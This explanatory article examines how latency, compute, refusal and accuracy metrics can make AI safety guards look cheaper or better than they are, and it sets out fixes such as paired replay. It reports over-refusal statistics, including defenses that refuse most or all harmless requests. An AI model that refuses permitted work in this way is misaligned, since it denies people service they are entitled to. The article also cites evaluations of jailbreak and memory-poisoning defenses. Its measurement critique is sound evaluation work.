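# Metric artifacts that make safety interventions look cheaper or better than they are

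## How the cost and benefit of a safety intervention are measured

A safety intervention is a change to an AI system that is meant to reduce harm. Some interventions change the model itself, such as refusal training, in which developers train the model to decline requests for dangerous help. Others leave the model unchanged and add a defensive prompt, which is a standing instruction that accompanies every request, or a guard, which is a separate classifier that blocks requests or responses it labels unsafe. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described how they screen the traffic of their public products.

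Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how a safety intervention can make a model less useful. The company released Claude Fable 5 with a guard that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model, which it calls a fallback. Such a guard can flag harmless content (a false positive) or miss content it should catch (a false negative). Anthropic deliberately set the guard to also catch some requests that were very likely harmless, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August 2026 the company retrained the guard and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Whether a trade-off like this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the guard prevents and how much useful service it blocks, and most people who have to decide see only a few summary numbers for each.

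### The four usual numbers

The benefit is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attack goals for which a judge decides that the system produced the harmful output. An attack goal is one harmful output that a tester tries to obtain. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful, refused or correct. Anthropic trained its first "constitutional" guards on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, then tested them by running 10,000 machine-written attack prompts against its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of the prompts succeeded without the guards and 4.4% with them.

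A system that refuses everything would score a perfect zero on that measure, so developers also report a false-refusal rate. A false refusal is a harmless request that the model declines or a guard blocks. In Anthropic's test, the guards raised the refusal rate on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) across 21 open-weight models between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones, so stricter models were not reliably safer. One small model, Airavata, refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts in a benchmark and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the toxic ones.

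Safety interventions are also measured by their effect on capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a known way of marking them. The loss of general ability that an intervention causes is its safety tax. Refusal training changes the model's parameters and can therefore change any answer. A guard does not change the answers it lets through, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, accordingly reports little or no loss of accuracy on harmless prompts for two guards and a defensive prompt. But a guard can still lower a benchmark score by blocking questions. Coverage and answered accuracy distinguish blocked questions from wrong answers. Coverage is the share of all requests that get a substantive answer, and answered accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct.

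The last number is either latency, the time from sending a request to receiving the response, or compute, the amount of processing the system uses. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) defines latency in a typical way, as the average time per prompt, including the defense's own work. The five defenses that *SoK* compares add between 0.21 and 29.68 seconds of latency. A safety check can also use compute without making the user wait. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI sometimes runs one of its checks asynchronously, which has this effect. Anthropic reported that its first guards increased compute by 23.7% over the unguarded model.

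### What goes into each number

All four numbers have the same construction. Somebody decides what to count in each case (a 1 if the attack worked, say, or a number of seconds), adds it up over a set of cases, and divides by how many cases there are. That set is the denominator. The effect of the intervention is then the difference between two such averages:

effect = (sum of m₁ over D₁) / |D₁| − (sum of m₀ over D₀) / |D₀|

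Here m is the thing counted, D is the set of cases in the denominator, and |D| is its size. The subscript 1 marks the system with the intervention, and 0 marks the baseline system. The difference measures the effect of the intervention alone if m₁ and m₀ count the same thing, D₁ and D₀ contain the same cases, and the two systems differ in nothing else. The most direct way to meet these conditions is a paired comparison, which means running the same requests with and without the intervention and comparing the results request by request.

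A metric artifact is a change in a reported number that comes from how someone computed it, not from a change in what it is supposed to measure. It can come from what the evaluator counts, the choice of cases, or the choice of baseline.

A model's score under a safety intervention depends on which answers the evaluator counts. In September 2026 the testing firm Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5.1, whose guard passes flagged tasks to two other Claude models if the tester turns that option on. On one benchmark, SRE Bench, those models helped with 195 of 262 tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a score of 22.90% if their successes count and 10.69% if every such task counts as a failure. Both scores are calculated from the same answers. The higher score describes what a customer gets with the fallback on, while the lower one credits only the tasks that Fable 5.1 finished without help. According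 to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators of the earlier Fable 5 had also made different choices about this, with one including the fallback answers in its scores and another publishing both versions.

A guard's measured false-refusal rate also depends on which harmless cases are in the test. *PGuard* (2026) reports tests of one family of guards on several kinds of harmless material. On two benchmarks of innocent requests that look risky, versions of the guard wrongly blocked between 6.12% and 15.35% of requests on average. The range was 3.69% to 5.05% on ordinary text traffic and 0.11% to 0.60% on multimodal traffic, which is not limited to text. Adding more of the multimodal traffic to the test would therefore lower the overall false-refusal rate without any improvement to the guard. Text and images are both channels, meaning paths by which content enters or leaves the system. Other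 channels include tool calls, messages between agents, memory and written reasoning.

Even the unit of counting can vary. Anthropic stated that Fable 5's guard triggered a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, recorded fallbacks in about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions, and in 2% of tasks on a different benchmark of real-world work. These figures are compatible because sessions and tasks are different units, and a benchmark full of graduate-level science doesn't represent a normal week of customer use.

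The baseline is the easiest of these to overlook because headlines often omit it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to Anthropic's first guards. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the new guard flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as an 87% drop in refusals, using the 0.38% from the original evaluation as the baseline. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* also reports refusal rates on production traffic for the other systems tested, including 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036% for an intermediate design. The new guard's rate is 32% lower than the previous generation's and 39% higher than the intermediate design's.

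Anthropic also reports the guard's compute use against several baselines. The new guard uses 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation, and about a fortieth as much as an experimental design that used 1.5 times as much as the previous generation. Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1% if the guard ran on the traffic of its model Claude Opus 4.0. These figures are consistent (3.5% of the previous generation's 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%), and by any of them the guard uses little compute. The phrase "40 times cheaper" compares the guard with the experimental design, though it sounds like a comparison with whatever customers had before.

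### The estimand

A bare "4.4%" or "87%" lacks an estimand, the exact quantity that a reported number is supposed to estimate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces this idea from statistics with an imaginary clinical trial. Researchers randomly assign patients to the standard treatment or a new one and follow them for three years. Of the patients on the standard treatment, 40% survive, compared with 65% of those on the new one. These percentages are estimates, and they describe the patients in the trial. The conclusion that the new treatment is better concerns the estimand, which is the chance that a patient from the wider population would survive three years under each treatment.

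If the researchers had compared three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under the new one, the new treatment would tend to look better even if it did nothing, because more people survive two years than three. A larger trial would not help, since it would only estimate the wrong difference more precisely. No competent medical journal would print this comparison, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often have the same defect. They add that matching the estimands is not enough. Survival may be the wrong measure, or an incomplete one, if the new drug has terrible side effects or nobody can afford it.

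*Outcome-blinded sample size re-estimation for externally controlled single-arm trials using baseline covariates* (2026) summarizes the standard 2019 framework in medical statistics, in which researchers define a treatment effect by naming the treatment conditions, the population, the endpoint and the summary taken over the population. The same four items apply to a guard with little change. The conditions might be one model with and without the guard, and the population might be the harmless requests that a service receives in an ordinary month. The endpoint might be whether a request gets an answer, and the summary might be a difference in percentage points. Changing any of the four means estimating a different effect, even if the label is similar.

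A single run of a system can also be used to estimate several different quantities. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) distinguishes several, including success on the tasks as tested, success on a stated target mix of tasks, and success weighed against cost, and warns against treating a ranking by one as a ranking by another. Generalizing from test items to the world requires further assumptions. A benchmark score is an average over its items, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out conditions for interpreting it as performance on unseen data, including that the test data be independent of the model and that there be enough of it.

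### Artifacts, noise and misreporting

Noise from too little data is a different problem from an artifact. The 0.38-point rise in refusals came from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 conversations, and Anthropic said it was not statistically significant. Another sample might have shown a larger rise or none. The 87% drop is therefore measured from a rise that was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the original evaluation. Noise shrinks as the sample grows, and standard tests estimate how much to expect, but researchers often omit them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

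A metric artifact biases a measurement in one direction, and a larger sample does not remove the bias. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes one that the researchers caught in time. The language model they used as a judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, and these refusals were concentrated among successful attacks. Had the researchers counted "no verdict" as "no harm", they would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defense. Collecting ten times as many responses would have narrowed the margin of error but left the same bias.

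A measurement error can make a defense look better than it is without anyone intending it. A mild case occurred in a public demonstration Anthropic ran in 2025, when its automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one of the questions. Rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions, so the effect was small.

A developer misreports a result when it knowingly alters a figure, or when it computes a rate over two denominators and knowingly publishes the more flattering one as if it were the only candidate. An innocent artifact differs in what the developer knew, which readers can seldom determine. They usually don't need to, because recomputing the number over the right cases and against the right baseline exposes the error either way, provided the developer has published enough to allow it. Anthropic published the other refusal rates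 and the failed significance test, which is why anyone can see the problems with the 87% figure.

### A service with 1,000 requests

In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000 harmless requests. Most are short. The rest are long, and they are slower and harder to handle.

| Requests | Number | Time without the guard | Correct without the guard | Wrongly blocked by the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
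| Short | 900 | 2 seconds | 90% | 0 |
| Long | 100 | 20 seconds | 50% | 60 |

The operator then adds a guard, which adds 0.5 seconds to every request. A blocked request returns after those 0.5 seconds with no answer, and all other answers are unchanged. The misleading figures in later sections are calculated from this setup.

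## Speed and compute measured only on requests that were completed

To measure how a guard affects latency, an operator usually starts with the server's log, which lists response times only for requests that got an answer. In the example above, the log holds 1,000 response times before the operator adds the guard and 940 afterwards, because the guard blocks 60 long requests. Those 60 took 20 seconds each, about five times the overall average, so removing them lowers the average. The guard also makes every completed request 0.5 seconds slower, but this offsets only part of the drop. Mean latency on completed requests falls from 3.80 to 3.27 seconds, so the service appears 14% faster.

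This is a form of survivorship bias, because the measured cases differ from those that dropped out. It affects percentiles even more than means. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of requests finish, falls from 20 seconds to 2.5. Long requests made up 10% of completed requests before the guard and 4.3% afterwards (40 of 940), so the slowest 5% now includes some short ones. If the guard had blocked 52 long requests, the 95th percentile would have been 20.5 seconds, but blocking one more would have lowered it to 2.5. The 99th percentile still falls among the long requests and correctly rises from 20 seconds to 20.5.

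Counting the blocked requests as fast responses increases the error. Each block takes 0.5 seconds, so the mean over all 1,000 requests drops to 3.10 seconds. Every additional block improves the guard's score, and a guard that blocked everything would have a mean latency of 0.5 seconds. The paired comparison uses only the 940 requests that got an answer both with and without the guard, and it recovers the true delay.

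| Calculation | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, completed requests | 3.80 s | 3.27 s |
| 95th percentile, completed requests | 20 s | 2.5 s |
| Mean, all requests, a block counting as a response | 3.80 s | 3.10 s |
| Mean, the 940 requests completed both times | 2.77 s | 3.27 s |
| 95th percentile, the same 940 requests | 2 s | 2.5 s |

The misleading change of −0.53 seconds is therefore the sum of a real slowdown of 0.50 and a change in the mix of requests worth −1.03. In general, suppose a guard blocks a share b of requests, and that without the guard those requests take L_b seconds on average, compared with L for all requests. Removing them lowers the mean by

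b × (L_b − L) / (1 − b)

In the example, this is 0.06 × 16.2 / 0.94, or 1.03 seconds. The guard could have delayed every request by one second and the reported mean would still have fallen slightly. If the guard mostly blocked short requests, L_b would be smaller than L, and the guard would instead look slower than it is.

### Truncation by death

Medical statisticians face the same problem when patients die before researchers can measure an outcome. If a trial compares quality of life after one year, the value for patients who died doesn't exist, rather than being merely unrecorded. Statisticians call this truncation by death. If a new drug keeps very frail patients alive, average quality of life among survivors may fall even though the drug harmed nobody. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem, because the survivors in the two arms of the trial are no longer comparable.

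In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a solution called principal stratification. It sorts patients by what would happen to them under both treatments. Some would survive either way, some only on the new drug, some only on the old one, and some on neither. The drug's effect on quality of life is well defined only for patients who would survive either way, because only they would have a quality of life under both treatments. Each patient receives only one treatment, so nobody can see which survivors would also have survived on the other drug, and researchers have to rely on assumptions to estimate or bound the effect.

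Requests are easier to study than patients because a tester can send the same request twice. Replaying all 1,000 requests with and without the guard shows directly that 940 get an answer both times and 60 get one only without it. The operator can then report a delay of 0.5 seconds for the first group and a loss of service for the second. The two results can't sensibly be combined, because a request that never gets an answer has no response time.

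Replay is less reliable when a model's behavior varies from run to run. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured this variation while testing defenses against memory poisoning, where an attacker plants false information in the notes an AI agent keeps between sessions. Bhowmik used only harmless conversations, changed only the defense, and compared answers question by question. Even with random sampling turned off, the undefended agent's accuracy on the same conversation differed by up to 3.0 percentage points between runs, so Bhowmik ran every condition three times and took a majority vote on each question.

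Requests that depend on one another are harder to pair. One of Bhowmik's defenses blocked 9 of 2,250 conversation turns, and accuracy rose by 4.7 points. Bhowmik did not count this as a benefit, because a blocked turn changes what the agent stores afterwards, so the defended and undefended agents were answering from different memories. In one conversation, only 31% of the answers under this defense matched the undefended agent's word for word, compared with 100% under a defense that never blocked anything. Latency comparisons in a long chat would have the same problem if a guard blocked an early message.

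### Short refusals and token cost

Developers often measure compute in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and most providers charge by the token. A refusal is usually much shorter than an answer. Suppose the model in the example writes 100 tokens a second, so that short answers have 200 tokens and long ones 2,000, and that a blocked request returns a 10-token message. When the operator adds the guard, average output falls from 380 tokens per request to 261, an apparent reduction of 31%. Averaging over only the answered requests still gives a misleading drop, to 277 tokens. Those same 940 requests also averaged 277 tokens without the guard, so the guard didn't shorten their answers.

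*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines how many of a guarded system's refusals the guard itself produces, but it also reports a real defense that reduced compute in this way. The defense, SAGE, wraps each request in additional text, which adds roughly 150 tokens to the input. On four of five models, a request still used less compute with SAGE than with no defense, because the outputs were much shorter. SAGE also used less compute on every model than ECSO, a defense that makes up to four model calls per request. The last column below gives refusals of harmless requests paired with an unrelated image.

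| Model | Output tokens per request, without → with SAGE | Cost per request, without → with SAGE | Harmless requests refused, without → with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,148 → 316 | $0.00063 → $0.00032 | 79% → 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,087 → 280 | $0.00288 → $0.00091 | 21% → 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 232 → 157 | $0.00009 → $0.00010 | 78% → 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 656 → 96 | $0.00185 → $0.00154 | 20% → 88% |
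| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,311 → 470 | $0.02196 → $0.00982 | 63% → 23% |

The paper's cost appendix puts SAGE's refusal rates on the Gemini models at 76–100%, slightly different from the 74–100% in its main results, and Zhang, Guan and colleagues conclude that rates this high rule out deploying it on those models. The image causes some of these refusals, since two of the Gemini models refused more than three quarters of the requests without any defense. The cost figures can't be matched exactly to the refusal rates because they average over harmful and harmless requests in all settings. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, SAGE more than halved the average cost even though it reduced refusals of harmless requests with images, so such refusals can't fully explain the saving. Short refusals of harmful requests, which a defense is supposed to produce, probably account for part of it.

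A second possible case involves PPL, a filter that rejects requests whose wording is improbable according to a language model. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes rule-based filters such as PPL as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, partly because they add so little overhead. The researchers measured overhead on Open Assistant, a collection of user requests. On harmless requests from the same collection, models with PPL fully refused 43–45% of the time, compared with 2–3% without a defense. If the token totals include those refusals, more than two fifths of the requests contributed almost no output. The researchers don't explain in the main text how they counted them. PPL may well need little compute, since it scores each request only once, but a low token total on this traffic is weak evidence for that.

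Bhowmik avoids the problem by counting the defense's own tokens separately. The formula for overhead is

overhead = tokens used by the defense / tokens used by the undefended agent

Shorter answers cannot reduce this number, because the formula leaves out the agent's own compute under the defense. Two of the four defenses made no model calls and had an overhead of 0%. The overhead was 1.5% for a defense that checked each incoming turn, 3.0% for one that checked each retrieved memory, and 4.5% for all four together. The formula would also leave out the extra compute if a defense made the agent write longer answers, so a complete account also needs the agent's compute on the same questions with and without the defense.

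### Timeouts and requests that nobody sent

Client timeouts can also remove slow requests from an average. Most client programs give up after a fixed time, and many tests leave these timeouts out of the latency figures. Suppose the clients in the example give up after 20.2 seconds. Every request finishes in time without the guard, but with it, the 40 long requests that get past the guard would need 20.5 seconds, so they all time out. The log then contains only the 900 short requests, and their mean and 99th percentile latency are both 2.5 seconds. These are the best latency figures in the example, even though the service no longer answers any long requests.

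A testing program can also hide delays by never sending the requests that would have been delayed. Brooker's *Open and Closed, Omission and Collapse* explains this effect, which the engineer Gil Tene popularized as "coordinated omission". The simplest test, called a closed loop, sends a request, waits for the response, records how long it took and then sends the next one. Real users don't wait for each other, so an open-loop test sends requests on a schedule, whether or not earlier ones have finished.

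In Tene's standard illustration, 100 requests arrive every second at a system that answers each in 1 millisecond for 100 seconds and then freezes for 100 seconds. Half of the 20,000 requests arrive during the freeze and wait 50 seconds on average, so the overall mean response time is about 25 seconds. A closed-loop tester records 10,000 responses of 1 millisecond, then sends one more request and waits 100 seconds for it. Its mean is 11 milliseconds and its 99th percentile is 1 millisecond, because it counts the freeze as one slow request and omits the other 9,999 that users would have sent.

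Smaller stalls can also distort the results. Brooker simulated a server that was busy 80% of the time and usually took about 0.1 milliseconds per request, but took 10 milliseconds for one request in a thousand. The 99th-percentile latency was below 1 millisecond in a closed-loop test with one client, but above 25 milliseconds in an open-loop test, where requests piled up behind each slow one. When Brooker made clients retry any request that took longer than 15 milliseconds, the retries added load, which caused more delays and more retries, and the queue grew without limit. A guard that is usually fast but sometimes calls a slower model has the same kind of uneven delay, so a closed-loop test could miss most of its effect on users.

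Many tools for testing language-model servers cap the number of requests in progress, which has a similar effect. Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, warn that such tests miss the delays that occur when traffic arrives freely. They also found that testing tools can overstate latency. They ran several tools against a simulated server with almost no delay of its own, so nearly all the recorded latency came from the tools. At a target of 1,000 requests a second, single-process tools added between 8 milliseconds and 58 seconds, while Inference Perf, the tool the paper presents, added 0.63 milliseconds. A tester whose software adds several seconds to every measurement could easily conclude that the half second added by a guard is negligible.

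The share of all requests that miss a deadline is a more reliable measure. Wei, Qian and colleagues (2026) use it in *Serve Now or Improve Later?* to study AI agents that share processors between serving users and improving themselves. They count a request as bad if it fails or finishes late, and they measure time from when the request was due to arrive, so time spent in a queue counts. In the guard example, if blocked requests count as failures, a 30-second deadline gives 0 bad requests without the guard and 60 with it. A 2.2-second deadline gives 100 without the guard and 1,000 with it. But a 5-second deadline gives 100 either way, because the long requests were already late without the guard, so a report should give results for more than one deadline.

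### Medians and per-token averages

Summary statistics can hide slow requests even when the data include all of them. The median, for instance, depends only on the middle of the distribution, so almost half the requests could become a hundred times slower without changing it much.

One example is BACGUARD (Ndebugre, 2026), which protects web applications, not AI models, by checking whether a user is allowed to see the data in a request. Fixed rules settle most requests and a language model examines the rest. In a test with 300 simultaneous requests, 10% of which went to the language model, the median response time was 27.7 milliseconds. The requests that went to the model took about 2 seconds, so the 95th percentile was also close to 2 seconds. If the other 90% took about as long as the median, the mean was around 225 milliseconds, eight times the median. Throughput fell from 232 requests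 a second without BACGUARD to 42 with it.

In a separate comparison of designs, Ndebugre reports a median of roughly 1 millisecond for BACGUARD, against 1.39 seconds for a version that consults the model on every request. The 1-millisecond figure is accurate, but it covers only the time the guard takes to decide, and BACGUARD decides the median request without consulting the model. Ndebugre states that medians do not represent the full impact, and suggests that services with strict limits on slow responses restrict the model checks or run them in the background.

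Reports on ordinary language-model servers have had the same weakness. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025) write in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* that the original papers on two influential systems, vLLM and Orca, mainly gave median latency, and that later work found some requests were very slow. Reporting several percentiles would fix this. The 99th alone would not be enough, since Agrawal and colleagues found one system that was faster than vLLM at the 99th percentile but slower around the 90th.

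They also criticize a common measure that divides a request's total time by the number of tokens in the answer. In their example, two users each wait 10 seconds before the model starts writing at 20 milliseconds per token. The measure is 1.02 seconds per token for the user who gets 10 tokens and 0.03 for the user who gets 1,000, though both had the same unacceptable wait. Chandrasekar and Kramberger recommend this ratio, arguing that engineers can detect an overloaded server from a jump in its 99th percentile. The ratio can be useful to an engineer watching one service for changes and still mislead a researcher comparing two systems.

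Time per token is a poor measure of a guard because a guard changes the length of responses. A 10-token block message returned after 0.5 seconds takes 50 milliseconds per token, while a 200-token answer returned after 2.5 seconds takes 12.5 milliseconds per token. Counting blocked requests would therefore make the guard look slow on time per token but fast on mean latency.

### The choice of baseline and traffic

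Developers usually express overhead as a percentage, which depends on how much time or compute the system used without the guard. In the example, the guard's half second is 25% of a short request and 2.5% of a long one. Anthropic's 1% compute estimate for its newer guard is based on the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0, and the same guard compute would be a larger percentage for a model that uses less compute. The estimate also gives little information about how long users wait or how much compute the guard would use during a wave of attacks.

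A slow baseline can also make a safety intervention look like a speed improvement. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety check to a method for speeding up a large model, in which a small model drafts each passage and the large one verifies it. On harmless math and science questions, a version of Qwen3-32B ran 2.06 times as fast with SafeSpec as it did with neither the safety check nor the speed-up method. The paper also reports that the model ran 2.14 times as fast with the speed-up method alone, so the speed gain came from that method, and the safety check made responses about 4% slower.

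Xu and colleagues also report results for harmless traffic and attacks separately. When SafeSpec flags a passage, it goes back a step, inserts a reminder to consider possible harm, and samples up to 20 new continuations. It did this 0.04 times per prompt on the harmless questions and 3.81 times per prompt on attacks, where it ran at 0.87 times the speed of the plain model. On XSTest, which tests for excessive refusal, it did this 0.32 times per prompt and ran at 1.83 times the plain model's speed.

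A single average over harmless requests and attacks would mostly reflect the mix the tester chose. If all prompts took equally long on the plain model, a test set with 1% attacks would give an overall speed of 2.03, and one split evenly would give 1.22. Xu and colleagues argue that attacks are a small share of real traffic, which makes the figure for harmless requests the better guide to everyday speed. They also point out that some slowdown under attack is a sign that the defense is working. A defense that simply stopped and refused would do less work on attacks, but in their tests a version of SafeSpec that did this refused 73% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 10% for the full system.

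These speeds are still averages. Agrawal and colleagues found that a standard form of the same drafting technique lowered the median time per token by a factor of 1.3 but raised the 99th percentile by a factor of 1.16. Users also waited longer for the first word. Agrawal and colleagues recommend separating the contribution of a new idea from that of the engineering around it. They cite NanoFlow, a serving system that increased throughput 1.91-fold. Its developers' own tests showed that the central idea contributed only 16% when isolated.

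A mismatched baseline can also make a defense look worse. In an earlier version of *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik reported that the defense that checks retrieved memories reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but the defended and undefended agents had used different models. When Bhowmik ran the undefended agent on the defended agent's model, its accuracy fell by 2.9 points. The remaining 1.5 points from the defense were not statistically distinguishable from zero. When both agents used the model from the paper's current version, accuracy was 0.6 points higher with the defense (95% confidence interval −2.6 to +3.8).

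## Refused cases left out of the denominator

The guard in the example also appears to make the model more accurate. Without it, the model answers all 1,000 requests and gets 860 right (810 of the 900 short ones and 50 of the 100 long ones). The guard blocks 60 long requests. If the model would have got half of those right, as it does with long requests in general, 830 of the remaining 940 answers are correct. Accuracy on answered requests rises from 86.0% to 88.3%, even though the remaining answers are unchanged and users receive 30 fewer correct ones.

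### Coverage and answered accuracy

Suppose a system receives N requests, answers C correctly and W incorrectly, and leaves the rest unanswered. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) uses these counts to define four rates, shown here with their values in the example.

| Rate | Formula | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (C + W) / N | 100% | 94.0% |
| Answered accuracy | C / (C + W) | 86.0% | 88.3% |
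| Overall accuracy | C / N | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Wrong-answer rate | W / N | 14.0% | 11.0% |

Şenol calls the wrong-answer rate the hallucination rate, though some researchers use that name for the share of answered requests that are wrong. Two identities connect the four rates:

wrong-answer rate = coverage × (1 − answered accuracy)

overall accuracy = coverage × answered accuracy

With the guard, the wrong-answer rate is 0.94 × 0.117, or 11.0%. A system can therefore lower this rate by answering more accurately or by answering fewer questions.

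The change in answered accuracy depends on which requests drop out. If the model's accuracy is a on all requests and a_b on the share b that the guard blocks, answered accuracy rises by

b × (a − a_b) / (1 − b)

In the example, this is 0.06 × 0.36 / 0.94, or 2.3 percentage points. The formula for the misleading drop in latency has the same form. A guard that mostly blocked easy requests would lower answered accuracy instead.

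*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations in Multimodal Systems through Retrieval-Augmented Reliability-Aware Inference* (Hariharan, Xu and Yan, 2026) gives the counts behind a similar rise. The system classifies an image by comparing it with labeled examples, and withholds its answer if the closest examples are too different from the image or disagree with one another. On 5,000 test images, reported accuracy rose from 85.84% to 88.88%, but the second figure covers only the 4,452 images the system answered. It classified about 3,957 of those correctly, which is 79.1% of all 5,000. Of the 548 answers it withheld, 61.13% would have been correct. Hariharan and colleagues also report coverage (the share of images answered) and tell readers to interpret the error rate alongside it.

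Şenol's own results follow the same pattern. The method prompts a model to assess whether it knows enough before it answers. Across eleven models and 817 questions about common misconceptions, average accuracy on answered questions rose from 86.9% to 89.7%, and the wrong-answer rate fell from 13.1% to 8.9%. But the models answered only 87.6% of the questions on average, so accuracy across all questions fell to about 79%. When prompted only to reason step by step, the models had correctly answered an average of 68.7% of the questions they declined under Şenol's method.

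A single system's score can depend heavily on how the evaluator treats refusals. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) gives results for Ideogram 4, an image generator, on a test of how much of a requested text appears in the picture. On short English texts, it scores 44.9% if refusals count as zero and 72.4% if they are excluded. Its scores on the other five groups of texts are the same either way, so excluding refusals raises the average over all six from 63.5% to 68.1%.

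### Withholding answers at random

A system can lower its wrong-answer rate by withholding answers at random. Suppose the operator in the example removes the guard and deletes 60 of the 1,000 answers at random. On average, this removes about 8 of the 140 wrong answers and about 52 correct ones. The wrong-answer rate falls from 14.0% to 13.2%, while overall accuracy falls from 86.0% to 80.8%. Answered accuracy stays at 86.0%.

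Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, explain this by the value that each metric assigns to an unanswered question. Overall accuracy treats it as a wrong answer, and the wrong-answer rate treats it as a correct one. Some researchers subtract the wrong-answer rate from overall accuracy, which puts an unanswered question halfway between a wrong answer and a correct one. Answered accuracy ignores unanswered questions, so it doesn't count the loss from not answering them.

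*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) defines a metric called risk reduction, the share of the original errors that a system no longer passes on to users. The lottery would score 6% and the guard 21%. A system that referred every case to a doctor would score 100%, although its coverage, which the paper also defines, would be zero.

The problem can affect rankings of models. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models with questions about randomly chosen people, businesses, paintings and other subjects. One of its hallucination rates excludes declined questions and measures the share of answers that don't match the subject at all. GPT-5 mini had the lowest rate, 7.69%, followed by GPT-5 at 8.20%. But GPT-5 mini declined 49.67% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 10.07%. Dividing by all questions would only widen GPT-5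 mini's lead, to about 3.9% against 7.4%, because every declined question would count as a success. Robertson and colleagues warn that declining too often can severely limit a model's usefulness.

A developer can produce the same effect with a prompt. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, gave models instructions that made them more or less willing to answer short factual questions. For each of five models, they compared the run with the most refusals to the run with the fewest. The run with more refusals was always more accurate on the questions it answered but less accurate across all questions.

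### Comparison at equal coverage

Researchers can check whether a system makes better decisions or just answers less often by comparing systems at the same coverage, the share of requests answered. The approach comes from research on classifiers that can decline to answer, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1970 paper by Chow. The evaluator ranks the answers by a confidence score and withholds the least confident ones. The error rate among the rest, called the risk, equals 1 minus answered accuracy. Repeating this for every possible cutoff gives a risk–coverage curve. The risk falls quickly as coverage shrinks if the confidence score is good. If the score is useless, the curve is flat, because withholding answers at random leaves the risk unchanged on average.

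Zhang and colleagues use two imaginary models to show why this is necessary. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has a far lower wrong-answer rate (0.05% against 8%) but also far lower overall accuracy (4.95% against 72%). Neither metric shows which model is better at deciding when to answer. The second might also be 99% accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

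*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) applied this method to models that label text as safe or unsafe for content moderation. When a model abstains, a human reviews the text. Hu sent the least confident half of each model's decisions to review and compared the error rate on the remaining half with the rate expected if the reviewed half had been chosen at random. Six general-purpose models all had lower error rates than the random baseline, by 7.4 to 13.5 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the remaining half was 8.4%, compared with 17.3% under random review, while OLMo-2-7B still got 24.7% of the remaining decisions wrong.

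In the guard example, the guard reduces risk only because it leaves fewer long requests answered, and long requests are harder. At 94% coverage, the risk is 11.7% with the guard, compared with 14.0% if the withheld answers are chosen at random and 8.5% if a perfect selector withholds 60 wrong answers. These figures make the guard look moderately good at avoiding errors, but the operator could get the same 11.7% by switching it off and refusing 60 long requests at random.

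Methods can't always be compared at equal coverage. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that equal coverage is the only fair basis for comparing a method that sets its own coverage with methods that need a cutoff. But in the paper's tests, no cutoff on semantic entropy, an established measure of uncertainty, could lower coverage to the required level.

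Lower risk at equal coverage also doesn't show that a system is better at choosing what to withhold, since it may give better answers. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects for TruthRL, a method that trains a model to abstain. On average, the original model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that the trained model declined. Withholding the original model's least confident answers, using the strongest of three confidence scores, worked just as well, with 84.6% of the withheld answers wrong. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

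### Best-case and worst-case bounds

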